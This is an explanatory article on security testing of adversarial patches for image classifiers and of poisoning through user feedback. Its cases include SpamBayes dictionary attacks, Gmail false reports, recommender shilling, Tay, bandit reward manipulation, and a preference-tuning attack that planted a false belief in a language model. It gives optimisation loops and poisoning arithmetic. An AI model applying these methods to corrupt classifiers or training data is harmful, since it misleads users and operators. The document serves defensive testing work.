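# Adversarial patches on vision systems and poisoning of systems that learn from user feedback, as security tests

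## The two test scenarios and the terms they need

An adversarial patch is a confined image region, visible to people, that an attacker optimises to make a vision model err wherever the patch appears. It changes the camera input to a finished model. Feedback poisoning instead changes what the next version of a machine-learning system learns, by manipulating the ratings, reports, clicks, votes or preference labels on which the system trains. Security testers stage both attacks in repeatable trials to measure how often they succeed and how much a defence helps.

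In *Adversarial Patch* (2017), Brown, Mané and colleagues photographed a table with a banana and a notebook on it. VGG16, an image-recognition network, labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. The researchers then put a printed sticker on the table and took another photograph, which the network labelled "toaster" with 99% confidence. The banana was still in plain view, and nobody had altered the network or edited the image file.

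The other scenario needs many messages or ratings and some patience. Gmail's spam filter learns partly from its users, who can report a wrongly caught message as "not spam". *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview drawn from Google's work against abuse, describes groups of spammers that reported massive amounts of spam as "not spam", hoping that the filter would learn to let it through. Bursztein counts at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018, but gives no figure for how much they changed the filter.

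In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of effect in the laboratory. They invented an animal, the "wag", and trained a small language model on ratings that rewarded the claim that wags exist. The model chose the false claim in 5% of multiple-choice trials before the attack and in 51% or 65% afterwards, depending on how the attacker worded the prompts.

### Scores, loss and the gradient

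A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. VGG16's categories are many kinds of object, while a spam filter's are spam and legitimate mail. The model computes a score for each category, uses a standard formula to turn the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and outputs the category with the highest probability. The "97% confidence" above is one of these probabilities, and it does not mean that the network is right 97 times out of 100 on pictures like this one.

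The loss is a number that measures how wrong an answer is. For classifiers the usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct category:

loss = −ln p(correct category)

If "banana" is the correct label, the loss on the first photograph is about 0.03. On the second, "toaster" has a probability of 99%, so "banana" has at most about 1% and the loss rises above 4.

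The gradient lists how fast the loss changes when each adjustable number changes slightly. Training uses the gradient with respect to the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour. The training program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples. An attacker who knows the weights can instead compute the gradient with respect to the pixels. He holds the model fixed and adjusts the pixels inside the patch until the probability of "toaster" is high across many backgrounds and positions. In the simplest case, a poisoner doesn't compute a gradient himself. He supplies misleading examples, and the provider's own training program then adjusts the weights in the direction he wants.

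### Retraining and preference tuning

A service that retrains on user data collects its users' messages and reactions, mixes them with other training examples, runs training again and replaces the old model with the new one. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, divide a poisoning attack into stages that follow the same process. The attacker shapes bad data to blend in with ordinary data, and it enters during collection, often from sources that nobody fully checks. Training on it then distorts the model, and the fault appears after deployment. User feedback gives attackers an easy way to add bad data because the service invites strangers to contribute.

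For language models, the relevant form of retraining is preference tuning. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and preference tuning raises the probability of responses that people rated or ranked higher and lowers the probability of those they rated or ranked lower. It measures both changes against a reference copy of the model so that the new version does not drift too far from it. Some methods learn from single thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, while others need pairs of responses in which a person preferred one to the other.

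A chatbot user can choose the prompt and the rating, but the model writes the response, so an attacker cannot type a false sentence directly into the training data. Hillel and colleagues got round this by asking the model to flip a coin and, depending on the result, to state either that wags exist or that they do not. They then upvoted the false statement whenever it came up.

### Evasion and poisoning

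*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts attacks partly by the stage at which they happen. An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model but not the model itself. Data poisoning changes what a model learns by corrupting its training data. Adversarial patches are a form of evasion, and feedback poisoning is data poisoning through ratings, reports, clicks, votes or preference labels.

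The two attacks differ in timing and reach. A patch acts at once on the scene it is in, and its effect ends when somebody removes it. But as Brown and colleagues point out, one person can spread the damage by designing a patch and publishing it for others to print. Poisoned feedback has no effect until the provider retrains the model. After that, it can affect every user of the new model until the provider retrains on cleaner data or rolls back to an earlier version.

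This makes poisoning slower to test. A patch trial needs a photograph and one pass through the model, while a poisoning trial needs a training run. A careful tester also repeats the training without the poisoned examples, to separate the attacker's influence from the ordinary effects of retraining. The damage can also be hard to see because, as Zhao and colleagues note, deep networks have enough capacity to memorise poisoned samples while performing almost as well as before on ordinary inputs. In the wag experiment, for example, the model's score on a general-knowledge benchmark stayed around 60%, so a provider who watched only that score would not have noticed the poisoning.

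Some attacks are hard to classify under these terms. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a mark, which may look like a sticker, and a false label to some of the training images, then shows the same mark to the finished model. BadNets, a 2017 attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe as the first backdoor poisoning attack, used a small patch in this way. Unlike an adversarial patch, it required tampering with the training data. Ratings can also be hard to classify. In 2017, a group of users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star reviews to lower the ranking of CNN's mobile app. Bursztein counts this as data poisoning, but under the stricter definition it is data poisoning only if a model trains on the reviews, and rating fraud if they only lower an average.

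### The parts of a test case

A test case is a repeatable trial for which the tester sets the threat model, procedure, measure and pass criterion in advance. The tester starts with an asset, meaning something that needs protection, such as the label a vision system gives a road sign or the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. The tester then describes the attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget in the threat model.

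A test has to state the attacker's goal exactly, because the goal determines what counts as success. The goal is untargeted if any wrong answer from the classifier will do, and targeted if the classifier must give a specific wrong answer, such as "toaster". A patch that often causes wrong answers but rarely the answer "toaster" does well on the untargeted goal and badly on the targeted one.

An attacker's knowledge of a model can range from full to very limited. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights and training data, while a black-box attacker has access only to its outputs. White-box tests show how a system performs in the worst case, though they may look unrealistic because few outsiders have a company's weights. The designer of an adaptive attack also knows which defence the system uses and builds the attack to get past it. Vassilev and colleagues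 consider such attacks necessary for evaluating defences, because researchers have repeatedly published defences that worked against weak attacks but later failed against stronger ones.

Access describes which parts of the system an attacker can act on. For example, an attacker may be able to put a sticker in front of a camera but not edit the image file, or rate a response but not write one.

The budget is the limit on what the attacker can do. For a patch, it is mainly the share of the picture that the patch covers and, in black-box settings, also the number of queries to the model. For poisoning, it is the number of examples the attacker supplies and the poisoning ratio, which is their share of all training examples. Small ratios can be enough. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless.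 A tester should also record the absolute number, because Hillel and colleagues found, in a related experiment with false financial news, that success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and much less on the number of clean ones. The number of accounts also matters if a service caps what each user can contribute. With a cap of five ratings per user, an attacker who needs 200 ratings needs 40 accounts.

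The procedure sets out how to run the trial and how often. An undefended baseline is the result with no defence in place, measured both with and without the attack. Testers need both measurements to tell whether a low success rate comes from the defence or from a weak attack.

Three measures recur in the literature. Attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker meets the stated goal. Clean accuracy is the accuracy on unattacked inputs, which testers report because a defence can stop attacks but leave the model too inaccurate for ordinary use. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which a proof guarantees the same answer under every attack within a stated limit. It is a stronger claim than a low attack success rate, which covers only the attacks that testers tried.

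Filled in for the sticker and for the wag, the list looks like this:

| Part | Sticker: Brown and colleagues | Ratings: Hillel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | The label that a classifier gives to a picture | The factual answers of a language model that trains on user ratings |
| Goal | Any picture with the patch in it receives the label "toaster" | The model affirms that wags exist |
| Knowledge | White-box on five models; black-box with a patch built on four models and tried on a fifth | Black-box |
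| Access | The attacker adds a patch to the scene and cannot change the model | The attacker chooses prompts and ratings; the model writes the responses |
| Budget | One patch, at each of several sizes | About 200 of 2,000 training examples, a poisoning ratio of 10% |
| Procedure | Insert the patch at random places in 400 random test images for each size | Train on the mixed data, then ask questions that omit the coin-flip prompt |
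| Undefended baseline | No defence; an ordinary picture of a toaster as the control | No defence; 5% false answers before the attack |
| Measure | Attack success rate | Rate of false answers, and the score on a general benchmark |
| Pass criterion | None | None |

The control in the sticker column is an ordinary picture of a toaster, used to check whether any such picture would make a network output "toaster". Brown and colleagues found that it did so far less often than the patch, so the optimisation accounts for most of the effect.

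The same attack can look alarming or harmless depending on which measure is reported. The 65% figure for the wag comes from questions with two answer choices. When the researchers asked the model openly what a wag is, it reverted to its earlier answers, even with up to 5,000 training examples and poisoning ratios as high as 40%. The false claim appeared only in a preliminary run with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, where it turned up in 16% of the answers.

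Neither study set a pass criterion. They didn't need one to show that an attack exists, but someone deciding whether to release a product does. Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset", a curated collection of attacks and normal content that a retrained classifier must predict accurately before it goes into service. For the adversarial patch, an operator could require that it succeed no more often than the ordinary picture of a toaster. The tester has to set the threshold before the trial, because people who have seen the results tend to choose a threshold that the system meets.

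### Residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the chosen defences are in place. Risk here combines the likelihood of a successful attack with the severity of its consequences, so a success rate is only part of it. People use the term "residual risk" for three different things, and a sound test statement distinguishes between them.

Measured residual risk is based on which attacks still succeed, or how much effort they still require, when the tester runs the test case with the defences switched on. *Input threats*, guidance from the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, gives the example of a cap on queries. At one query per minute, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week. That delay may reduce the remaining risk to a level the organisation will accept, especially if somebody is watching for suspicious use. The same guidance says an adversarial patch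 needs only tens of queries, which would take less than two hours at that rate.

A trial does not measure risk outside the threat model it tests. An attacker can get around the cap on queries by building a patch on a similar model of his own, without querying the target, or by spreading his queries over many accounts. The two studies have similar gaps. Brown and colleagues found that their printed patch worked to some extent on a commercial recognition app, but only when it filled a significant part of the picture, which their main trials could not have predicted. Hillel and colleagues used open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and point out that commercial systems may have safeguards that they could not evaluate. Their percentages therefore give no estimate, high or low, for a commercial chatbot. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that adversarial tests can close off many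 routes and make an attack more laborious, but that because testing has limits, organisations that put models to high-stakes use may need other measures as well.

Accepted risk is risk that a system's owner knows about and decides to tolerate because further defence would cost too much or interfere too much with ordinary use. It can include a measured attack success rate or a gap in the threat model, provided someone has written the gap down. The NIST taxonomy doesn't recommend an acceptable level because tolerance depends heavily on the application. If a sticker makes an app that sorts holiday photos label bananas as toasters one time in ten, the app's owner can accept that, but the same rate would be far too high for a camera that reads road signs.

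## Spam filters, chatbots and recommenders that learned from their users, 2004–2018

### How a spam filter scores words and retrains

SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, had more than 700,000 downloads by 2008. It learns from messages labelled "spam" or "ham" (legitimate mail). Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked it in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), partly because it relied on learning alone, while filters such as SpamAssassin combined a learned component with other checks.

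The filter splits each message into tokens, which are mostly words, and gives every token a score between 0 (ham) and 1 (spam). The raw score of a word w is

P(w) = N_H × N_S(w) / [N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w)]

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and ham messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. If half the training set is spam, P(w) is the share of messages containing w that were spam.

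A word that has turned up only once or twice would get an extreme score on very little evidence, so the filter pulls the raw score towards a default value x:

f(w) = [s × x + N(w) × P(w)] / [s + N(w)]

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain w, and s sets the weight given to the default. To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 tokens with the most extreme scores, excluding any between 0.4 and 0.6, and combines their scores into a message score with a standard statistical method. By default, it labels a message ham if the score is 0.15 or less, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" otherwise. The "unsure" label is also a nuisance, because users then have to search a second folder for real mail or read the doubtful messages in their inbox.

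Spam changes, so the filter has to keep learning. Nelson and colleagues assumed an organisation that trains one filter on everybody's incoming mail and retrains it periodically, for example every week. Anyone who can email the organisation can then add to its training data. The researchers let their attacker write the body of a message but not its header, and assumed that the organisation would always label his messages as spam. The messages are unsolicited junk, so that label is correct, and the attack works even if every user reports mail honestly.

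### The dictionary attack and the focused attack

Suppose that the training set holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and that the word "tender" appears in 19 ham messages and one spam message. Its raw score is 1/20, or 0.05. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, values chosen here for easy arithmetic, the smoothed score is

f = (1 × 0.5 + 20 × 0.05) / 21 ≈ 0.07

The word therefore counts as good evidence of legitimate mail. Now an attacker sends 101 messages that contain "tender", and the organisation trains on them as spam. The word has now appeared in 102 of 5,101 spam messages, while the ham counts remain the same:

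P = (5,000 × 102) / (5,000 × 102 + 5,101 × 19) ≈ 0.84

The smoothed score is also about 0.84, so a word that used to count in a message's favour now counts heavily against it. The attack affects common words less. If "meeting" had appeared in 190 ham and 10 spam messages, its score would rise only from 0.05 to 0.36. Words that the attacker leaves out get slightly lower scores, because the total number of spam messages has grown and their own counts have not.

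In the dictionary attack, the attacker knows only the language of the victim's mail and puts a whole dictionary into each message. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary of 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in posts to Usenet, an early system of online discussion groups. The Usenet list worked better because it included the slang and misspellings that people use in real mail. Adding 101 such messages to a training set of 10,000 made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate messages. A user who loses that much mail may switch the filter off, which lets all the spam through.

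The focused attack blocks one specific message. In the paper's example, a contractor wants to stop a client from receiving a rival's bid, so he sends the client junk mail containing the names of the rival company, its products and its employees. These names are likely to be rare in the client's mail, and rare words are the easiest to poison, as the arithmetic above shows.

In the main trial, the attacker sent 300 messages to an inbox of 5,000. The paper gives this as 16% of the original training set, but 300 is 6% of 5,000. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words in the target message, the filter's decision changed for 60% of the targets. With half of the words guessed but 100 attack messages, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time. These percentages are rough because the researchers used 20 target messages. They also proposed a defence that tests each message's effect on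 accuracy before training on it. This defence caught the dictionary messages but missed the focused ones, because the focused attack has little effect on how the filter classifies other mail.

### False reports against Gmail

The attacker in the SpamBayes study could not choose how his messages were labeled. Nelson and colleagues noted that an attacker who could get his messages labeled as ham (legitimate mail) might do more damage, because he could train the filter to let spam into the inbox. The spammers who reported their own mail to Gmail as "not spam" were attempting this.

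Bursztein, who led Google's anti-abuse research team, calls this tactic model skewing because it aims to shift the boundary a classifier has learned between acceptable and abusive mail. He wrote in 2018 that his team regularly saw it from some of the most advanced spammer groups, so the four attempts he counted were not isolated cases. Attackers also did the reverse, flagging legitimate content as abusive to hurt a competitor or take revenge. Bursztein reproduces a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor.

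His account is good evidence that attackers repeatedly tried to poison a large commercial filter, but it does not show whether they succeeded, because he gives no figures for the effect. He also does not give the number of false reports, their share of the training data or the number of accounts behind them. Gmail combined several classifiers with a system that tracks senders' reputations, so an attacker who skewed one component would still have had to get past the others.

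### Fake profiles in recommender systems

A recommender system uses other people's ratings to predict which products or films a person will like. A seller can try to improve a product's position by creating fake users who praise it, which is called shilling. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, measured how well this works on data from MovieLens, their research group's film recommendation site. The data held about a million ratings of 3,404 films by 7,463 users, on a scale from 1 to 5.

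They attacked two kinds of recommender. A user-user system looks for people with similar tastes. To predict how Anna will rate a film, it finds the 20 people most similar to her who have rated it. It then starts from Anna's own average rating and adds a weighted average of how far each of those people rated the film above or below their own average:

prediction = Anna's average + Σ w × (neighbour's rating − neighbour's average) / Σ |w|

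The weight w measures how closely a neighbour's ratings agree with Anna's. An item-item system instead finds the films most similar to the one in question and averages Anna's own ratings of them.

A fake profile must therefore resemble a real user's and give an extreme rating to the target film. Lam and Riedl built two types of fake profile. RandomBots gave the other films random ratings around the site-wide average of 3.6. AverageBots gave each of those films random ratings around its own average, which many sites publish. Both types rated every film, giving the target films 5 to promote them ("push") or 1 to suppress them ("nuke").

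The researchers attacked 22 films, ranging from unreleased titles to old favourites. They counted how many of these films appeared, on average, in a user's top 40 recommendations, because half of all searches on MovieLens ended within the first 40 films. The table shows the results of the push attacks with 100 fake users. The "after" figures are calculated from the percentage increases that Lam and Riedl report.

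| Recommender and fake profile | Rise in predicted rating | Target films in the top 40, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| User-user, RandomBot | 0.83 | 0.57 | about 10.0 |
| User-user, AverageBot | 1.30 | 0.57 | about 11.5 |
| Item-item, RandomBot | 0.07 | 0.24 | about 0.8 |
| Item-item, AverageBot | 0.47 | 0.24 | about 0.5 |

In the user-user system, more than half of the attacked films ended up in an average user's top 40. As few as 25 AverageBots raised the films' predicted ratings by a full point. The item-item system was much less affected, probably because the ratings it averages come from the real user, and the bots can only change which films count as similar. RandomBots meant to suppress films made this system recommend them more often, and Lam and Riedl could not say why.

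New and obscure films were the easiest to push in the user-user system. If only eight people have rated a film, a hundred bots can easily fill most of the 20 places in a neighbourhood. Sellers have the most to gain from promoting new products, so attackers are most likely to target items that are especially vulnerable.

The attacks barely changed the system's usual measure of quality, the average error of its predictions over all films, which rose by at most 0.023 points on the five-point scale. An operator could still have caught these bots easily, since hardly any real person rates 3,404 films, but Lam and Riedl expected real attackers to be more subtle. They also searched MovieLens for real shilling of new films and found no sign of it.

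### What Tay repeated and what it may have learned

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter and two messaging services. Within a day Tay had praised Hitler and posted other abuse, and the company took it offline. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (25 March 2016), Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised for the tweets. He admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack" but did not explain what it was, and wrote that Tay would return only when Microsoft could better anticipate malicious intent.

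Microsoft gave journalists two explanations for Tay's behaviour by e-mail. One, quoted in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), attributed it to learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". The other, in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". The first explanation matched Microsoft's publicity, since Tay's website had promised that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". It also became the popular account, that Twitter users taught a chatbot to be racist in less than a day.

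Much of what Tay posted was copied from users rather than learned. If a user wrote "repeat after me", Tay repeated whatever came next. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) reconstructed the day from tweets and from posts on 4chan, the forum whose users later attacked CNN's app. Forum members began baiting Tay at about 11:00, apparently without knowing how it worked. At about 16:50 one of them discovered the command, and five minutes later another posted instructions. The Verge, in a report archived by the AI Incident Database, looked through Tay's more than 96,000 tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copied this way.

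Tay would have posted a copied sentence even if its underlying model had not changed, so the post is not evidence of data poisoning. The blogger at first claimed that the copied phrases had entered Tay's language system and come back in later conversations. He withdrew the claim the same day because he could find no case in which Tay reused them.

Tay also posted some offensive tweets without the command. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, the inventor of atheism". A later account in the AI Incident Database treats this as language that Tay had picked up from the trolls. The blogger thought it more likely that the program had clumsily joined phrases from the large body of text on which Microsoft had built it. He had no access to the code, and neither explanation can be checked from the tweets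 alone. Checking them would require Tay's logs, or a copy of the bot with learning switched off that could answer the same questions.

PromptRiskDB, which reproduces entries from the ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists Tay as a case in which users skewed a chatbot's training data through its "repeat after me" function. That may have happened if Microsoft trained Tay on those exchanges, but the public evidence shows only that Tay repeated what users told it to say. Tay is therefore a weak example of feedback poisoning, though it does show that Microsoft failed to anticipate abuse.

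Chatbots can nonetheless pick up abuse from their users. The blogger quotes one developer who found that his own bot had turned racist a day or two after he activated it, and who traced the change in his logs to a single user. This is one person's anecdote, but it links particular inputs to later behaviour, which the public record on Tay does not. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* later tested, in a controlled study, how hard it is to inject toxic language into a chatbot that learns from its conversations after release.

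### Attacks on bandit learners

A bandit learner chooses repeatedly from a set of options and receives a reward only for the option it chose. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine, and researchers call the options "arms". A news site can use one to decide which article to show, with a click as the reward. The learner updates its estimates after each reward, without a separate retraining run.

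The learner also has to divide its time between the option that looks best and others that might turn out to be better. A simple method, ε-greedy, picks an option at random with a small probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest average reward so far. In a common version, ε shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the round number. Another method, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus to each option's average reward and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is large for options the learner has rarely tried.

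*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who can alter the feedback a learner receives. In each round, the learner chooses an option, and the attacker sees the choice and the resulting reward and may change the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker tries to make the learner choose an inferior target option in almost every round while keeping the total change to the rewards small.

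The attacker never changes the target option's rewards. When the learner picks a different option, the attacker lowers the reward just enough to keep that option's average a safe margin below the target's. Suppose the target averages 0.50 and the margin is 0.10. Another option has an altered average of 0.40 after being picked four times, and its true reward the fifth time is 0.70. To keep the average at 0.40, its five rewards must add up to 2.00. The first four add up to 1.60, so the attacker lowers the fifth to 0.40, a reduction of 0.30. In the actual attack, the margin depends on how noisy the rewards are and shrinks as the learner collects more data on the target.

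The attack is cheap because the learner soon does most of the work. Once the target looks best, ε-greedy chooses it whenever it is not exploring, and those rounds cost the attacker nothing. He pays only when the learner explores and happens to land on another option. If ε is 1/t, the expected number of exploratory rounds in T rounds is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/T ≈ ln T + 0.58

This comes to about 9.8 for 10,000 rounds and 14.4 for a million, so a hundredfold increase in rounds adds only about half again as many in which the attacker might have to alter a reward. The average alteration is roughly the true gap between the rival and the target, plus an allowance for noise, so the total alteration grows with the logarithm of time. If the attacker instead raised the target's rewards, he would have to alter them in nearly every round, and the total would grow in proportion to time.

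Jun and colleagues also considered an attacker who subtracts the same amount from every rival's reward. This works only if the amount exceeds the largest true gap in rewards, which the attacker cannot know in advance. Their own attack adjusts to the observed rewards, so it does not require knowing the gap.

In a simulation with two options, ε-greedy chose the inferior one 6 times in 10,000 rounds without the attack and 9,994 times with it. In 10 million rounds, UCB chose the inferior option 156 times without the attack and all but twice with it. Later theory made the threat look somewhat worse. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (2020) reduced the total change to rewards needed to attack UCB, so that it grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of rounds, and proved a lower bound that leaves little room for further reduction. *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against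 Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) showed that an attacker can also succeed without altering rewards, by secretly changing which option the learner picks in a number of rounds that grows only logarithmically.

These results assume an attacker who can see every choice and reward and alter any reward, which a user with a handful of fake accounts cannot do. Jun and colleagues had in mind someone inside the data pipeline, at the point where a company's software matches clicks to the articles it showed. They also let the attacker lower a reward by any amount. A click is either recorded or not, so an attacker on a news site can't subtract 0.30 from it, and the researchers acknowledge that such cases need a new analysis. They tested the attack in simulations with artificial rewards, not on a working recommender.

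### Three settings that a poisoning test has to fix

The attacker's share of the data depends heavily on what the tester counts. When dictionary messages made up 2% of the SpamBayes training set, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail. Lam and Riedl's 100 bots were about 1.3% of the accounts but supplied roughly a quarter of the ratings, because each bot rated every film. Limiting the number of accounts would hardly have hindered those bots, but limiting the ratings per account would have removed most of their data. A test report that gives only one percentage can make an attack look far smaller than it was, so it should give the attacker's share both in the units the model learns from, such as tokens or ratings, and in the units the attacker has to create, such as messages or accounts.

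The retraining schedule determines how long a defender has to find poisoned data. With weekly retraining, an organisation has up to seven days to inspect new mail before the filter learns from it, whereas a bandit learner allows no such interval. The schedule can also help establish whether poisoning occurred. If Tay learned in batches and no batch ran on its first day, its posts that day could not have resulted from training on users' messages, even if they closely resembled them.

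Testers also have to state whether the attacker sees each update and can respond to it. The SpamBayes attacker sends his messages without seeing the filter's scores, whereas the bandit attacker recalculates after every round. Jun and colleagues discuss a learner, designed the same year by Lykouris and colleagues, that withstands an attacker who must prepare his changes before it chooses an option. Ma and colleagues studied a learner that updates only periodically, and their attacker poisoned a stored batch of past choices and rewards. A defence that holds against an attacker who must commit in advance may fail against one who sees each choice first. Real attackers often fall in between. A spammer with his own Gmail account can send himself a message and see where it lands, so he can learn whether his false reports are working but not how the filter has changed.

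## The first adversarial patches, 2017–2018

### From invisible noise to a visible sticker

Most early research on evasion attacks dealt with changes too small for people to notice. The attacker takes one picture x, picks a wrong category as the target and looks for an altered picture x′ that solves this problem:

maximise log P(target | x′), with no pixel value changed by more than ε

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, ε might be 0.03. Each change does very little, but a colour picture of 299 by 299 pixels has about 268,000 values, and the attacker can adjust all of them.

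This is of little use to an attacker who can only change the scene in front of the camera. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) list the obstacles in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Distance, angle and lighting differ from one picture to the next. An attacker can alter a road sign but not the trees and sky behind it. A camera may not register very faint changes, and printers get colours wrong. Kurakin and colleagues had shown in 2016 that a printed adversarial image could still fool a classifier when photographed with a phone, but they took the photographs almost head-on and used printed markers to straighten and crop each one.

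A patch avoids much of this trouble because the attacker can change a small region without limit, so the camera is sure to pick it up, and leave the rest of the scene alone. People can see the patch, but Brown and colleagues argued that the attack can still work, because many systems run with nobody checking each input, and a person who notices a strange sticker may take it for art.

Attacks had been confined to one region before. In 2016, Sharif and colleagues printed patterned spectacle frames that fooled a face-recognition system, but each pair was made for one wearer. SecML's *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet (Computer Vision)*, a software tutorial that alters only a car's number plate, refers to a 2017 paper on robot vision by Melis and colleagues. Brown and colleagues contributed a patch that an attacker could design without knowing the scene.

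### Expectation over transformation

They adapted a method from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, called expectation over transformation. The attacker chooses a range of transformations t that the picture may undergo, such as rotation or dimming, and optimises the average result over all of them:

maximise E[log P(target | t(x′))] − λ × E[distance between t(x′) and t(x)]

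E is the average over randomly drawn transformations. The second term penalises visible changes, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The program cannot try every transformation, so at each step it draws a few at random, computes the gradient through each and averages the results.

Athalye and colleagues first tested this on 1,000 flat images, each with a randomly chosen target label. They scaled each image to between 0.9 and 1.4 times its original size, rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees either way, and varied its position, brightness and noise. Under 1,000 new random transformations per image, the network gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with patterns meant to make the network label them "rifle" and "espresso", and photographed each 100 times from different viewpoints. The network labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs,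 a turtle in 2 and something else in 16. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59, a baseball in 10 and something else in 31. It labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

The method is not guaranteed to work in conditions outside the chosen range, and covering a wider range generally requires a larger change to the picture. This limits an attacker who has to keep the change inconspicuous, but a patch designer can make it as large as the pixel values allow.

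### The patch objective and the training loop

Brown and colleagues wrote A(p, x, l, t) for the picture that results when the program transforms patch p by t and pastes it into picture x at location l, covering whatever was there. The best patch is the p that solves

maximise E[log P(target | A(p, x, l, t))]

The average now also runs over pictures and locations, so the patch cannot depend on a particular background. The penalty for visible change is gone. The notebook that Brown, Mané and colleagues released as *Code from Adversarial Patch* carries this out as follows:

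1. Start with a uniformly mid-grey disc.
2. Draw a batch of photographs, and for each one draw a random position, a rotation of up to 22.5 degrees either way and a diameter between 10% and 100% of the picture's width.
3. Paste the disc into each photograph and clip the result to valid pixel values.
4. Run the network and compute the loss as if "toaster" were the correct label.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the patch's pixels, move them in the direction that lowers the loss, and return to step 2.

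The notebook repeats this 500 times. To build one patch for several networks, it updates the patch on each in turn. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.evasion* module, a public implementation of the attack, defaults to the same ranges and number of steps.

Clipping keeps the patch within the colours an image file can store, a wider range than a printer can reproduce. Brown and colleagues did not optimise their patch for printing, which they thought might explain why it did worse on paper than on screen.

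A linear classifier, whose scores are weighted sums of the pixel values, shows what the loop does. Suppose that the score of the true class leads the target's score by 3. The patch has ten pixels, each with a weight of 0.8 towards the target, which means that raising the pixel's value by 1 cuts the lead by 0.8. All ten start at grey, 0.5. The gradient favours brighter pixels, so the loop raises them until clipping stops them at 1:

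change in the margin = 10 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.5) = 4

The target now leads by 1. If there are only two classes, its probability has risen from about 5% to 73%. If the attacker could have changed each pixel by at most 0.03, the ten pixels would have moved the margin by only 0.24, and he would have needed more than 125 such pixels to change the answer.

In a second picture, the true class leads by 6. The same patch cuts the lead to 2, so the attack fails. The ten pixels are already at their limit, but six more of the same weight would make the attack succeed, which is why success rises with patch size. The objective uses log P, whose slope with respect to the margin is 1 − P. That slope is 0.88 for the second picture and 0.27 for the first, so the picture on which the patch still fails has about three times as much influence on training.

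In a deep network, the effective weight of a pixel depends on the values of all the other pixels. The program therefore has to recompute the gradient after every small step, and it may not find the best patch.

### Success by patch size, on screen and on paper

Brown and colleagues attacked five networks trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs: Inception v3, ResNet-50, Xception, VGG16 and VGG19. They published the success rates only as curves. Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, read the white-box curve as showing about 90% success when the patch covers about 10% of the picture. In a square picture, a disc of that area spans 36% of the width. Brown and colleagues also disguised patches as a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign, which by the same reading had to cover about 35% of the picture for a similar result.

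Brown and colleagues give no size threshold for a network that the attacker has not seen. They write that fooling one reliably takes a much larger area than an untargeted attack on a single picture with a known network, for which other researchers had needed to change only one pixel of a 32-by-32 image.

The researchers used a standard colour printer to make the sticker that caused VGG16 to classify the banana as a "toaster". This was a white-box test, because VGG16 was one of the five networks they had used to build the patch. They advised readers who print their own copy to keep it within 20 degrees of upright, close to the limit of the rotations used in training. They documented the physical test with photographs and a video. This shows that a printed patch can work, but they reported no success rate, so how often it works is unknown from this test.

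### LaVAN and patches that cover 2% of the picture

Karmon and colleagues studied how small a patch could be if it only had to work in digital images. They attacked Inception v3 with full knowledge of its weights, using a patch of 42 by 42 pixels that covered about 2% of a 299 by 299 image. Their optimization loop raised the target class's score while lowering the score of the class the network would otherwise choose.

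The researchers first made a separate patch for each combination of picture, target and location, always near a corner to avoid covering the main object. Shifting one of these patches by a single pixel brought back the original label with high confidence. They then made patches for 14 target classes that could be moved, by drawing a random picture from a set of 100 and a random location at every step. They tested these patches in the bottom right corner of 100 new pictures.

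| Patch | Target label with at least 90% confidence | Target label at any confidence | Original label lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One picture and location, unrestricted values | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Movable, unrestricted values | 43% | 89% | 100% |
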